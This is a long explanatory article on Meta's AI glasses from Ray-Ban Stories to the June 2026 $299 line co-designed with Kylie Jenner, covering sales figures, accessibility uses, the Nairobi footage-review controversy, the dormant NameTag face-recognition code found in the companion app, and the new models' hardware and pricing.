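# Meta's $299 AI Glasses and the Kylie Jenner Edition

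## How Meta came to sell camera glasses, 2021 to 2025

On 23 June 2026 Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began selling AI glasses under its own name for the first time. The line has three frame styles and starts at $299, and the television personality and cosmetics entrepreneur Kylie Jenner helped design one of the frames. Critics objected mainly that wearers might film people without their knowledge, and they also distrusted what Meta might do with the pictures. MacRumors reported in *Meta Launches Its Own $299 Smart Glasses Ahead of Apple's Debut* (2026) that Meta said on launch day it had explored face recognition for people the wearer knows but was not actively developing it.

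### What AI glasses are

AI glasses look like ordinary spectacles or sunglasses but contain a camera, microphones, speakers and a voice assistant. Most have no display, so the wearer sees only what they would see through normal plain, tinted or prescription lenses.

The camera sits at the front of the frame and takes photos or video from roughly the wearer's point of view when the wearer presses a button on the frame or speaks a command. Several microphones pick up commands, phone calls and sound for videos. Small open-ear speakers play sound towards the ear without plugging it, so the wearer can still hear their surroundings. A companion phone app imports the pictures, shares them with other apps and holds the settings. In the newer models, the wearer can also say "Hey Meta" to ask the assistant a question, including about what the camera is pointed at, and hear a spoken answer.

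A white light on the front of the frame, called the capture LED, blinks to alert other people when the glasses take a photo or video. People nearby can usually tell when someone is filming with a phone because the person generally has to hold it up, whereas someone wearing the glasses only has to look at the subject. In 2026, the light's effectiveness became a subject of dispute.

Display glasses add a small screen, which in Meta's version sits in the right lens and can show a message, a map direction or a preview of the photo the wearer is about to take. They are still some way short of augmented reality (AR), in which software lays digital objects over the physical world so that they seem to belong there. Meta has wanted to build AR glasses all along, and the camera glasses began as a stopgap.

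### Google Glass and Ray-Ban Stories

Google tried to sell camera glasses before Meta did. In 2013 it began selling Google Glass, a thin metal band with a camera and a tiny screen above the right eye, to selected buyers for $1,500. Some bars and cinemas banned the device, people began calling its wearers "glassholes", and Google stopped selling it to the public in January 2015. The camera was only one of the reasons it failed. Glass was expensive, its battery ran down quickly, and few people could say what they needed it for. It also looked so unlike ordinary glasses that wearers stood out and were easily suspected of filming.

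Later makers hid the electronics in more familiar frames. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, released Spectacles with a built-in video camera in 2016, and Amazon released smart glasses in 2019. Facebook entered the market with Ray-Ban Stories in September 2021, a few weeks before it renamed itself Meta. Monisha Perkash, a product director at the company, called them "a very important first step" towards AR glasses in an interview published in Time.

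Ray-Ban Stories cost $299 and came in classic Ray-Ban shapes such as the Wayfarer. According to Meta's *Introducing Ray-Ban Stories* (2021), they had two 5-megapixel cameras, three microphones and open-ear speakers, and recorded clips of up to 30 seconds. Meta doubled that limit the following spring. It hard-wired the capture LED and said it had designed the product with bystanders' privacy in mind. In March 2022, as sales began in Spain, Austria and Belgium, Meta also promised a publicity campaign to teach Europeans what signals to look for. It advised wearers to stop recording if anyone nearby objected and to take care around children. This advice is sensible, but it depends on the wearer's manners and on bystanders noticing the light.

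Few buyers seem to have kept using Ray-Ban Stories. UploadVR's *Ray-Ban Stories Reportedly Only 'Used Actively' By 10% Of Owners* relays figures from an internal Meta document from February 2023, which the Wall Street Journal obtained. Meta had sold about 300,000 pairs in some seventeen months, but only 27,000 people, or 9 percent, used theirs in a given month. Buyers returned 13 percent of the glasses, and users complained about connections, battery life and trouble importing their pictures. If the 300,000 includes the returned pairs, a little over 10 percent of the remaining owners were active. Meta did not answer UploadVR's request for comment. Nothing in the document suggests that people stopped using the glasses because of privacy worries.

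### The 2023 glasses and the arrival of the assistant

Meta began selling the first Ray-Ban Meta glasses, a redesign of Stories, on 17 October 2023, and kept the starting price at $299. Many of the new features listed in Meta's *Ray-Ban* (2023) seem to address complaints about Stories: a 12-megapixel camera, louder speakers that leaked less sound, five microphones, a lighter frame, and a slimmer charging case that held eight more charges. Video clips could now last up to 60 seconds at 1080p (standard high definition).

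Two changes in the redesign mattered more for the later dispute. The first let wearers livestream from their own viewpoint to Instagram or Facebook. A bystander who notices someone taking a photo can ask them to delete it, but strangers see a livestream as it happens. The second was a bigger, more noticeable capture LED, which Meta said would also signal livestreams.

The other addition was Meta AI, the company's assistant. At launch it was a test version that worked only in the United States and only by voice, but Meta said wearers would later be able to show the assistant things through the camera and ask about them. On Stories, the camera took pictures for the wearer to keep or share. Once the assistant could use the camera, a wearer might also take a picture only to ask about it, without meaning to look at it or save it, and people in the background would be in that picture as well.

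EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group that makes the glasses with Meta, reported in its *Q4/FY 2024 Results* (2025) that 2 million pairs of Ray-Ban Meta had been sold since launch, with sales accelerating strongly during 2024. It is unclear how much the assistant contributed, because the camera, sound and battery case had all improved at the same time and no figure separates their effects.

### What EssilorLuxottica does, and what Meta does

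EssilorLuxottica is a French-Italian company that owns Ray-Ban, Oakley, and large optician and sunglasses chains, including LensCrafters and Sunglass Hut. It has worked with Meta since 2019. In September 2024 the two signed a new long-term agreement to develop several more generations of glasses "into the next decade", as EssilorLuxottica (2024) announced.

According to the VR & AR Wiki, EssilorLuxottica supplies the frame design, lenses and manufacturing, and Meta supplies the cameras, audio, processors and AI software. A wiki is not the best authority, but the companies' own accounts are consistent with it. In the 2024 announcement, EssilorLuxottica offered its knowledge of the eyewear trade and its worldwide network of shops and wholesale customers, and credited Meta with the technology. Both companies sell the glasses, Meta through its own website and stores, and general retailers such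 as Best Buy also stock them.

Meta and EssilorLuxottica each get something they would struggle to build alone. Meta's apps run on phones that other companies design, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said he wants to turn glasses into "the next major technology platform". To do that, Meta needs frames that people will wear all day and opticians who can fit a prescription, both of which Google Glass lacked at first. EssilorLuxottica gets a new kind of product to sell in shops it already owns.

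In July 2025 a source told Reuters that Meta had also bought nearly 3 percent of its partner, EssilorLuxottica, and Bloomberg valued the stake at about 3 billion euros ($3.5 billion), according to Inside Retail's *Meta reportedly buys stake in EssilorLuxottica for $3.5 billion*. EssilorLuxottica's shares rose more than 5 percent the next morning. The stake gives Meta a share of the eyewear maker's profits and a reason to continue the partnership, but it is far too small to give it control.

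Meta and EssilorLuxottica also kept working together on glasses without the Ray-Ban name. They jointly announced the cheaper line in June 2026 in *EssilorLuxottica et Meta étendent l’accès à la catégorie des wearables* (2026), describing it as a shared collection under both their names. The label is Meta's own brand, but Meta did not start making glasses by itself.

### Four models in 2025

The partnership released two products in the four years before the summer of 2025, then four more in about three months. The starting prices below come from Meta (2025) for the Oakley Meta HSTN (pronounced "HOW-stuhn") and from EssilorLuxottica (2025) for the rest.

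| Model | On sale in the US | Starting price | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakley Meta HSTN | July 2025 (limited edition, $499); August 2025 (regular models) | $399 | A sports brand, sharper "3K" video, about eight hours of typical use |
| Ray-Ban Meta, second generation | September 2025 | $379 | 3K video, nearly twice the battery life of the first generation |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display | 30 September 2025 | $799, with wristband | A colour screen in the right lens, control by hand gestures |
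| Oakley Meta Vanguard | 21 October 2025 | $499 | A central camera with a 122-degree view, protection against dust and water, links to sports trackers |

Unlike the other models, the display model comes with a wristband, the Meta Neural Band, which detects electrical activity in the wrist muscles so that a small finger movement works like a click. Meta at first sold the glasses only in a limited number of American shops, and by launch day most locations had no free demonstration appointments until mid-October, Meta (2025) reported. That suggests early customers were eager, though it also reflects how few shops offered demonstrations.

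For most buyers the second-generation Ray-Ban Meta was the relevant product, and it was the first time that the entry price of a new Ray-Ban model had gone up. Meta kept the 2023 version on sale at $299 beside it. Somebody with $299 to spend in late 2025 could therefore still buy AI glasses from Meta, but only with two-year-old hardware and about half the battery life. So the price that drew attention in June 2026 was an old one. Meta had sold camera glasses at $299 since 2021, and the new line brought current hardware back down to it. (The gap to the Ray-Ban version may also have been narrower by then: The Next Web's *Meta launches its own smart glasses brand at $299* put the second generation at $359.)

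The 2025 models also made recording depend less on the wearer's decision. On Ray-Ban Stories, each clip needed a press or a spoken command. The Vanguard, when paired with a Garmin sports watch, can start filming by itself when a runner reaches a set distance or speeds up sharply. Meta was also extending "live AI", a mode in which the assistant stays on through a conversation, so the wearer does not have to call it each time. In September 2025 it could run for an hour or two. Meta (2025) said that it was working towards an assistant that is available all day, and named battery life as the obstacle. This may well be the most useful thing AI glasses could do for a wearer, but a bystander has more reason to worry about it than about any single photo, because an assistant that is always ready to help with what the wearer sees needs a continuous view from the camera.

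### Seven million pairs

EssilorLuxottica sold more than 7 million AI glasses in 2025, according to its *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026). That is an average of over 580,000 a month, nearly twice the total sales of Ray-Ban Stories in its first seventeen months.

The 2025 figure isn't directly comparable with the 2 million of the year before, because it covers every brand, including Oakley, while the older figure covers only Ray-Ban Meta, from October 2023 onwards. Even so, the growth is steep, and it shows in the accounts of EssilorLuxottica, which mostly sells ordinary glasses and lenses. Its revenue rose 7.3 percent in the first half of 2025 and 15.2 percent in the second, at constant exchange rates, and the company attributed the boost to the AI glasses. It also said that the glasses, along with American tariffs, had hurt its operating margin. The company had already set a target of enough factory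 capacity for 10 million pairs a year by the end of 2026, as UploadVR noted.

Sales figures don't show how many buyers still wear the glasses. A leaked document revealed that few owners of Ray-Ban Stories still wore them, and the published results for 2025 include no comparable number. I would guess that a larger share of owners still wear the later glasses, but the sales figure alone can't confirm that.

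### Blind and low-vision wearers

The camera on AI glasses is a convenience for most people, but it can partly make up for poor sight. A phone camera has to be held and aimed, which is awkward for someone already holding a cane or a guide dog's harness. A camera in a pair of glasses points where the wearer's head points and leaves both hands free.

Blind and low-vision wearers can ask Meta AI to describe what is in front of them, for instance to find an object in a room or read a food label in a shop. They can also call a sighted volunteer through Be My Eyes, a service with which Meta announced a partnership in 2024. The volunteer can see through the camera of the Ray-Ban Meta glasses and talk the wearer through a task. Meta's examples include cooking a meal and choosing a birthday card.

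The evidence for this comes from Meta, which has an interest in promoting the glasses, but parts of it are specific enough to be credible. Rehabilitation centres of the US Department of Veterans Affairs issue the glasses to veterans who are blind or have low vision, and the Blinded Veterans Association was writing a guide to their use in daily life. Institutions that work with blind people evidently find the glasses useful. Meta did not give the number of these users or an error rate for the descriptions. The missing error rate matters a good deal because a volunteer can ask the wearer to turn a packet round, but a wearer who cannot see the label has no easy way to catch the assistant misreading it.

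Some other forms of help need no camera. Conversation focus, which Meta announced in September 2025, uses the glasses' speakers to amplify the voice of the person the wearer is talking to, which could help people who have trouble following speech in noisy places. But reading a label or sharing a view with a volunteer requires a camera. A ban on camera glasses in a shop or clinic would also take those uses away from blind visitors, unless it made an exception.

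## Reviewed footage and hidden face-recognition code, January to June 2026

In the four months before Meta put its own glasses on sale, reporters made two discoveries about what could happen to pictures taken with the glasses. Two Swedish newspapers found that contract workers in Kenya were looking at wearers' footage, some of it very intimate. The magazine WIRED then found an unreleased face-recognition system in the phone app that works with the glasses. A bystander who notices the capture LED still can't tell who will look at the picture later or whether software will try to identify them.

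### The workers in Nairobi

Software that describes what a camera sees learns from examples, many of which people prepare by hand, marking and describing the objects in images and clips. Meta hired Sama, an outsourcing company with a large office in Nairobi, to do this work with footage from its AI glasses.

Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published their investigation on 27 February 2026, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses say they see users’ most intimate*. Their reporters spoke to more than 30 Sama employees, according to ChannelNews' *Meta Employees Caught Viewing Intimate Footage Through Smart Glasses*. The workers were assigned to label plants, vehicles and other everyday things, but said they had also seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, as well as bank cards and financial documents. The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses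 footage to Kenya with few safeguards* quotes one worker as saying, "We see everything – from living rooms to naked bodies." Another, quoted by Fortune (2026), doubted that the people in the clips knew about the camera, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording".

Software was supposed to blur faces before workers saw the footage. Workers told the Swedish newspapers that the blurring sometimes failed and left people recognisable. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see* stated that nobody had anonymised the footage before review. The newspapers' account is safer to rely on because their reporters interviewed the workers. Even when face blurring works, it does not hide other sensitive details, such as a bank card in the frame.

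Wearers may not have meant to record some of this. UploadVR's *Subcontractors see intimate Meta AI visual queries from smart glasses* points to an update that let the assistant use the camera whenever a question seemed to call for it, such as "what kind of plant is this?" The change made the assistant more useful, but glasses that mistook another sound for "Hey Meta" could then take a picture nobody had asked for. With live AI, available in the United States and Canada, they could record a video clip. UploadVR inferred this from how the glasses work, and no published figure shows how many of the intimate clips began that way.

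There is also no figure for how common such clips were. The Next Web calls them the ordinary residue of a camera that someone wears all day, which goes beyond the evidence. The newspapers' evidence was testimony from workers whose contracts typically included non-disclosure agreements. The agreements made it risky for them to talk and make their accounts hard for outsiders to check. Still, several workers described the same kinds of scene, and they had little obvious reason to invent them.

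Meta can argue that wearers consented, because its privacy policy, as The Next Web describes it, lets its systems process footage from people who opt in to sharing data for AI training. Labelling by hand is also normal in the industry, and Sama has done it for Google and Microsoft. But the policy contained little about people watching the footage, and a wearer who agreed to AI training could easily have assumed that only machines would process it. The Decoder also reported that users could not turn the processing off, so how much choice they had depends on the data and settings involved. Other people in the room, such as a partner or a guest, had not agreed to any of this.

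### How the contract ended

Meta's most concrete response was to drop the contractor, Sama. On 16 April 2026, seven weeks after the investigation appeared, Sama announced that Meta had ended a "major engagement at its Nairobi office", WHIO reported. Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice of redundancy. Most, but not all, of them worked on the cancelled contract, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*, so the total is a poor measure of how many people had watched footage from the glasses.

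Meta said that Sama "don't meet our standards", but declined to specify which standards or when it had made the assessment. Sama said it was surprised and that nobody had told it of any failing beforehand. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, said Meta was punishing the workers for talking to journalists. The Next Web reported that Meta did not respond to that claim.

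The timing fits Wambalo's explanation, but it would also fit if Meta had looked into its contractor after bad press and disliked what it found. Meta's account would have been more believable if the company had named the standard. A new contractor would not fix the problem the newspapers described, because Meta's own process sent the intimate clips from its glasses to Nairobi, and workers anywhere else would see the same things.

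Former Facebook moderators in Kenya had already been in court with Sama and Meta since 2022 over low pay and poor mental health support. Sama had since stopped doing moderation but still offered services such as data labelling. In early March 2026, the British privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, wrote to Meta asking how it handled footage from the glasses. Kenya's data protection office opened an investigation, and American consumers sued.

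### Facebook's earlier face recognition

Meta's interest in recognising faces predates the glasses. For years Facebook scanned the photos its users uploaded and suggested the names of friends who appeared in them. To do this it stored faceprints, numerical descriptions of faces that software can match against others. In November 2021 the company announced that it would shut the system down and delete more than a billion faceprints. The newsletter writer Weeks points out in *Meta’s plan to launch facial recognition while we’re distracted* that it kept DeepFace, the algorithm behind them. Meta could therefore still make new faceprints.

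Meta paid $650 million to settle a class action over the photo feature under an Illinois law that requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their faceprints, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas another $1.4 billion over similar claims. Both cases concerned pictures that someone had chosen to upload to Facebook, whereas glasses that recognise faces would also scan passers-by who have no Meta account.

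Meta tried to build face recognition into the first Ray-Bans with cameras in 2021 but dropped the idea because of technical difficulties and ethical questions, according to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026).

### The plan for NameTag

In February 2026 the New York Times reported, from internal documents, that Meta had returned to the idea of face recognition and was developing a feature called NameTag. It would let a wearer identify people in view and get information about them from the assistant, and Meta was considering launching it as early as that year. PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026) summarises two versions that engineers had considered. One would recognise only people already connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms, and the other could identify anyone with a public account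 on a service such as Instagram.

The first version would mostly remind wearers of names they had once known, which would help people who forget faces and, even more, people who can't see them. A blind wearer could learn that a friend had come into the room without waiting for the friend to speak. The documents included a plan to release NameTag at a conference for blind people before offering it to the general public. The second version would let a wearer learn the name of a stranger on a train, which is often enough to find the stranger's employer or home address.

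Much of the anger was about a passage on timing. Staff at Reality Labs, Meta's hardware division, wrote that the company would launch in a "dynamic political environment", when the groups likely to attack it would have "their resources focused on other concerns". This is hard to read charitably because Meta's staff expected civil-liberties groups to object and treated their distraction as an advantage, which goes further than the common practice of choosing a quiet moment for an unpopular announcement. Meta responded publicly in February that it was "still thinking through options" and would take a thoughtful approach before it released anything.

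On the day the story broke, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the Federal Trade Commission and state authorities to investigate. At the end of March, 64 organisations called the plan a "creepy and unacceptable escalation of surveillance" in a letter organised by the Consumer Federation of America (2026). EPIC (2026) reported that they sent it to Meta, EssilorLuxottica, the White House and several state attorneys general.

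A second letter followed on 13 April, led by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and signed by more than 70 organisations, including domestic violence, labour and immigrant groups. They wanted Meta to "immediately halt and publicly disavow" the plan and disclose any cases it knew of in which its wearables had been used for stalking, harassment or domestic violence, according to Biometric Update's *Meta urged to halt facial recognition glasses rollout, disclose law enforcement ties*. They feared that stalkers, scammers and federal agents could silently identify people (quoted in EPIC, 2026).

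The letter asked for cancellation. Quartz reported that its signatories believed "product design changes, opt-out mechanisms, or incremental safeguards" could not remove the danger. Their argument is more convincing against the public-account version than against one that recognizes only the wearer's friends. An opt-out helps only people who know about the feature and can find the setting. Limiting recognition to consenting friends would protect strangers better, provided that the software immediately discarded all other faces.

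### The system in the app

WIRED reported on 4 June 2026 that much of NameTag was already on people's phones. Its reporters had examined the glasses' companion app, called Meta AI, and found that Meta had added core components as early as January. That was a month before the company said it was thinking through its options. An outside researcher who publishes as Buchodi released a technical analysis alongside WIRED's report, *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete dormant face recognition pipeline*. It covers one version of the Android app and gives the sequence in detail:

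1. A small AI model looks for faces in a picture from the glasses.
2. A second model crops each face and straightens it, so that the eyes and other features sit in standard positions.
3. A third, much larger model turns the cropped face into a faceprint of 2,048 numbers.
4. The app compares this faceprint with others in a database on the phone.
5. If it finds a match, it shows the notification "Person recognized", followed by the name. If it finds none, it saves the cropped picture and the faceprint in a folder called "NameTagsPending".

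The fourth step compares faceprints using cosine similarity, a standard measure. A faceprint can be treated as an arrow in a space with 2,048 dimensions, and two pictures of the same person should produce arrows that point in nearly the same direction. For faceprints *a* and *b*, the measure is (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). The numerator multiplies the numbers pair by pair and adds the results, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. A result of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and a result near 0 means the faces have little in common. The developer has to choose how close to 1 counts as a match. Lowering that threshold lets the software recognize more of the people the wearer knows, but the wearer also hears more wrong names.

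The last step is the most troubling part of the design. The software has to make a faceprint of a stranger to check whether they are in the database, so even the friends-only version would scan everyone in view. This version of the app kept the unmatched faceprints, though it could have deleted them. The saved files survived a restart of the phone, and the researcher noted that such a collection is just what someone would need to identify people later, once a name became available. The folder name, "Pending," suggests the same purpose, but is weak evidence of what Meta would have done with the files.

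### What outsiders could reproduce

Buchodi ran the system twice with a test photo. In the first run, the database was empty, and the app saved the face and its faceprint as pending without showing a notification. For the second run, Buchodi added one faceprint to the database under the name of the philosopher Michel Foucault. This time the phone announced "Recognized Michel Foucault" and saved nothing to the pending folder.

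The test showed that the parts worked together, but one prepared match can't establish how accurate the software would be in a crowd, in poor light or with two people who look alike. The researcher also started the process by hand, so it's unclear what would have triggered it in normal use. It might have run on every face that came into view, or only when the wearer asked who somebody was.

EFF used static analysis, which means reading a program without running it, to confirm that the code was there. It also cited a researcher who had manually added a face to the database and found that the glasses then detected that face when it came into view. But EFF's description of the code as "present and active" is misleading, even with its qualification that consumers could not yet use it. Buchodi found that the card that would have introduced the feature did not appear on an ordinary account. The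 card was headed "Connections" and invited users to "Remember the people you met". The notification was meant to open a profile of the recognised person, but that screen was missing from the app.

The biggest unknown was whose faces the database would hold. The database sat in a part of the app that Meta can fill from its own servers, but the researcher saw no faces arrive on the test account. Meta told WIRED that it was "not building a central face database". That could be true if each phone received only the faceprints of its owner's friends. Someone would still have to make those faceprints from photographs, and Meta would have to hold them at least briefly if it sent them to phones. Meta declined to tell WIRED whether it had already created the profiles, how long the app would keep the faces of unrecognised people, or whether that data would ever go to Meta.

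WIRED later reported that the app had also contained a licence for face-recognition software from Rank One Computing, a Denver company that earns about 80 percent of its revenue from government customers, including the American police and military. The licence allowed for up to 10 million faceprints, according to The Next Web's *Meta face recognition for its glasses came from a Pentagon contractor*. That limit could point to the public-account version, since it far exceeds the number of friends anyone has, or it could equally be a standard limit that the vendor sells. The headline overstates the link, because the article itself describes the licence as existing alongside Meta's own system, and the three models that Buchodi examined resemble published open-source designs. Biometric Update's *Meta licensed ROC facial recognition, liveness for smart glasses project* is more careful, and notes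 that neither company has commented on the nature of their relationship.

### The removal and Meta's reply

Meta removed nearly all of the system on 5 June, the day after WIRED's report. The update took out the face-recognition code, the "Person recognized" alert and the folder for pending faces, according to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*. A few fragments stayed behind, such as a link to the profile screen that had never been there. Meta did not explain the removal or answer when WIRED asked whether it had planned the change before the story came out. (The Next Web's headline has Meta denying a connection, but the article reports no such denial.)

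Meta's representatives did not all make the same claim. Android Authority's *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026) reported that Ryan Daniels, a spokesperson, called the findings "merely evidence" that Meta was exploring face-recognition features and said that "nothing has shipped to consumers". He promised full transparency if Meta ever released one. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, called the reporting "absolutely dishonest". Andy Stone, the vice president of communications, first said that the company could not explain how the feature would work because "the feature does not exist". On 8 June he called it purely exploratory and said Meta had made no final decision.

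The narrow version of this argument has considerable merit. Ordinary users could not switch NameTag on, and no outsider has shown that it identified any member of the public. Software companies often include unfinished, switched-off features in their apps, and they abandon many of them. The missing profile screen suggests that this one was not ready. Meta had also dropped face recognition from its glasses once before, so a prototype did not make a launch inevitable.

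But Meta had sent about 100 megabytes of face-recognition models to customers' phones, along with a working database and the text of the notification, so "nothing has shipped" is true only in the sense that people could not use the feature. By the usual count, more than 50 million people had downloaded the app. That is several times the number of glasses sold, so most of them probably had none to pair with it. Meta could have explored the idea on its own employees' phones. Putting the system in the public app would have let it launch faster, and the internal memo had already discussed when to launch. "Exploratory" seems too weak a word, and Stone's first statement was wrong on any ordinary reading. The code is consistent with a product that Meta was preparing to release but had not yet decided to release.

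EFF considered the removal a win for the public but noted that Meta would not say whether NameTag might return, or what it had done with any data from internal tests. Meta could restore the system with another update. On launch day, Meta said it was not actively developing face recognition. That was a clearer answer than Stone had given two weeks before, but it fell short of the public disavowal that the 70 organisations had asked for in April.

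## The three models of June 2026: frames, hardware and prices

Meta let reporters try the new glasses in New York the day before they went on sale, according to Engadget's *Meta Glasses hands-on*. Ming Hua, Meta's vice president of wearable devices, told them the line used "the same hardware platform as our best-selling AI glasses". The main changes were to the frames, the charging case, the brand name and, for two of the three models, the price.

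### Frames, lenses and shops

The Adventurer is a plain rectangle, much like a Ray-Ban Wayfarer, and comes in two sizes. The Fury is thicker and squarer. The third frame is a slim oval in black or tortoiseshell. Meta called it Meta Glasses by Kylie in its launch post and Starfire on its product page. Its unique features include metal nose pads and an assistant voice modelled on Jenner's.

Meta advertised 26 styles, meaning combinations of frame, colour and lens. UploadVR's *Meta Launches Cheaper Smart Glasses Without Ray-Ban Branding* lists only fifteen for the Adventurer and Fury together, so Meta may have counted the Adventurer's two sizes separately. Buyers could choose clear, tinted or polarised lenses, or Transitions lenses, which darken in sunlight.

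According to Meta's announcement, the glasses went on sale in 17 countries: the United States, Canada, Australia and 14 in Europe, 11 of them in the European Union. Sellers included Meta's own shops, Amazon, Best Buy, and EssilorLuxottica's LensCrafters and Sunglass Hut.

All three frames take prescription lenses from -12 to +2.25 dioptres, the unit of lens strength. The range covers very short-sighted people, who need negative lenses, but leaves out many long-sighted people, who need positive ones. Meta's website fills prescriptions only down to -6, so anyone with a stronger one has to go to an optician. Under a new scheme called Rx Lens Swap, buyers can have an optician of their choice add prescription lenses after the purchase without losing the warranty.

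### What $299 bought

The $299 price applied to the Adventurer and Fury with clear or ordinary tinted lenses. Meta lists the Jenner frame from $399 on its product page and charges extra for Transitions lenses and prescriptions. UploadVR reported rounded prices of $330 with polarised lenses and $380 with Transitions.

Android Central's *Meta is helping your budget by launching three AI glasses at $299* (2026) wrongly gives $299 as the price of all three frames. Engadget and MacRumors reported $399 for the Jenner frame, in line with Meta's product page. About two weeks later, Android Central's *Why Meta's new smart AI glasses might not be for everyone* (Sutrich, 2026) described the line as "a duo of budget-friendly options" with a third, higher-profile one for celebrity fans. The mistake was easy to make because Meta's launch post gave a single starting price for the whole line and left out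 the $399.

The table compares American starting prices. The prices for the older Ray-Bans come from Meta (2023) and Meta (2025), and the autumn prices come from *Meta's newest smart glasses are its most affordable ones yet* (Gangwar, 2026).

| Glasses | On sale | Starting price | What the buyer got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray-Ban Meta, first generation | October 2023 | $299; reduced to $224 in the week of the June 2026 launch | Older camera, about four hours of battery life |
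| Ray-Ban Meta, second generation | September 2025 | $379 | 3K video, about eight hours |
| Adventurer and Fury | June 2026 | $299 | Much the same hardware as the second generation |
| Meta Glasses by Kylie | June 2026 | $399 | The same hardware in the Jenner frame |
| Ray-Ban Meta, third generation | September 2026 | $449 | Slimmer frame, up to nine hours |
| Adventurer with a plug-in case | October 2026 | $249 | A cheaper version of the June model |

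The Adventurer and Fury were therefore $80, or about a fifth, cheaper than the Ray-Bans with equivalent hardware. They were not the cheapest AI glasses that Meta sold that week, though, since the discounted first-generation pairs cost $75 less. (Engadget's launch report put the saving over current Ray-Bans at $100 to $200, which is more than the starting prices support.)

The saving also depends on the frame and lenses. An Adventurer with Transitions lenses cost about as much as a second-generation Ray-Ban with ordinary lenses, and the Jenner frame cost $20 more than that Ray-Ban. A buyer who wanted the cheapest usable pair could reasonably have bought the old stock, but for most people with $299 to spend, the new line was better value.

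Conversation focus, the voice amplifier announced in 2025, is free for only three hours a month, according to Engadget's *Meta Glasses review*. Using it for longer requires a Meta One subscription at $20 a month. That is $240 a year, nearly as much as a pair of the $299 glasses.

### The date of the launch

Launch day was the first day of Prime Day, Amazon's yearly sale for subscribers, which ran from Tuesday 23 June to Friday 26 June (Chain Store Age, *Amazon Prime Day returns June 23-26*, 2026). Amazon was one of the shops selling the new glasses, so the overlap was convenient for Meta. It may also explain the $224 price on the old Ray-Bans.

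Meta did not mention Prime Day in its launch post, and the overlap could be a coincidence. Amazon usually holds the sale in July. It took major global events into account when moving it, according to a Reuters report cited in TechRepublic's *Amazon Moves Prime Day, Keeps Four-Day Shopping Event for 2026* (2026). Reporters who discussed Meta's timing mostly wrote about its competitors. Curry (2026) argued in *Meta Launches $299 Smart Glasses as Apple, Google Prepare Their Own* that Meta wanted to win customers before a wave of similar devices arrived. Apple was reportedly aiming for late 2026 or early 2027.

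### Camera, battery and fit

The camera takes 12-megapixel photos and 3K video at 30 frames a second. It can also film in standard high definition at 60 frames a second and in a lower resolution at 120, according to *META Adventurer Glasses*, a product page from the British retailer Currys. The frame has six microphones and 32 gigabytes of storage, enough for more than a thousand photos. It withstands splashes and light rain but not swimming.

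A single video clip can last up to three minutes, three times as long as on the 2023 glasses. The longer limit is useful to a parent filming a school play, but it also lets a wearer film a stranger for three minutes after touching the frame once.

In June Meta also introduced "dynamic photo", a setting that takes several pictures in quick succession and recommends the best one. Engadget's reviewer thought it would be useful for moving subjects such as children and pets.

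Meta promised over eight hours of battery life. Its legal notes base that figure on a day with 30 questions to the assistant, ten photos, five 90-second videos, 100 minutes of audio, 40 minutes of calls, and some messages and notifications. Continuous music or calls would empty the battery in about five hours. Meta also claimed up to eight hours for the second-generation Ray-Bans, but that test included only 70 minutes of audio and calls, half as much as the new one. The new glasses may therefore last somewhat longer in practice, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the older test also included seven minutes of livestreaming.

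The charging case folds flat when empty, so it fits in a jacket pocket while the wearer has the glasses on. Meta says a fully charged case holds up to 40 more hours of charge, compared with 48 for the second-generation Ray-Ban case. Gizmodo's *Meta’s New AI Smart Glasses Drop Ray-Ban Branding and Add Kylie Jenner* gives 32 hours, which matches the first-generation case and is probably a mistake. Meta also began selling a $60 stand that fully charges the glasses within an hour.

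Several changes affect the fit. The hinges bend outwards for wider heads, the wearer can bend the tips of the arms, and the nose pads click into three positions. Only the nose pads were new. Meta had already put similar hinges and adjustable tips on the Ray-Ban Meta Optics Styles, a slimmer range for people who wear prescription glasses, but that range came with separate nose pads that the wearer had to swap. At the launch event, Android Central's reporter noticed little benefit from the adjustable arms but found that changing the angle of the nose pads made an immediate difference.

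The glasses, like the Optics Styles, also have an action button on top of the right arm, separate from the capture button. Pressing it starts a conversation with Meta AI without the wearer having to say "Hey Meta". The wearer can assign the button to something else, such as taking pictures, starting live translation, playing music or calling Be My Eyes. A blind wearer can then call Be My Eyes on a noisy street without speaking a command.

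### The disputed chip

Reporters at the same event gave different accounts of the processor. Android Central reported that the new glasses used an "upgraded chipset" from the Meta Ray-Ban Display, which gave them a slight advantage over other Ray-Ban and Oakley models. UploadVR and Tom's Guide's *I went hands-on with all of Meta’s new $299 smart glasses* reported that the chip was the same as in the second-generation Ray-Bans. The Verge, as quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Launches Cheaper Smart Glasses Without Ray-Ban*, said that the internal specifications were the same as those of the Optics Styles and that the battery lasted slightly longer.

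Qualcomm lists the Snapdragon AR1 Gen 1 as the processor of the Meta Ray-Ban Display, and TechInsights' *Meta Ray-Ban Display Teardown Reveals More Than Meets the Eye* confirms this from a pair its engineers took apart. Qualcomm's *Ray-Ban Meta Collection* page lists the same processor, as does its *Meta Blayzer* page for one of the Optics frames. So even if Meta did take the chip from the display glasses, that chip belongs to the same platform that its ordinary Ray-Bans already used.

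Meta could have used a faster variant of that chip, or tuned it differently, without changing the platform's name. That might explain what Android Central's reporter heard. But Hua's remark about "the same hardware platform" suggests otherwise, and the smoother conversations Meta demonstrated at the event could have come from its new AI model, Muse Spark, which was also coming to older glasses. This evidence is too weak to justify buying the new line for its processor.

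### Why Meta dropped the Ray-Ban name

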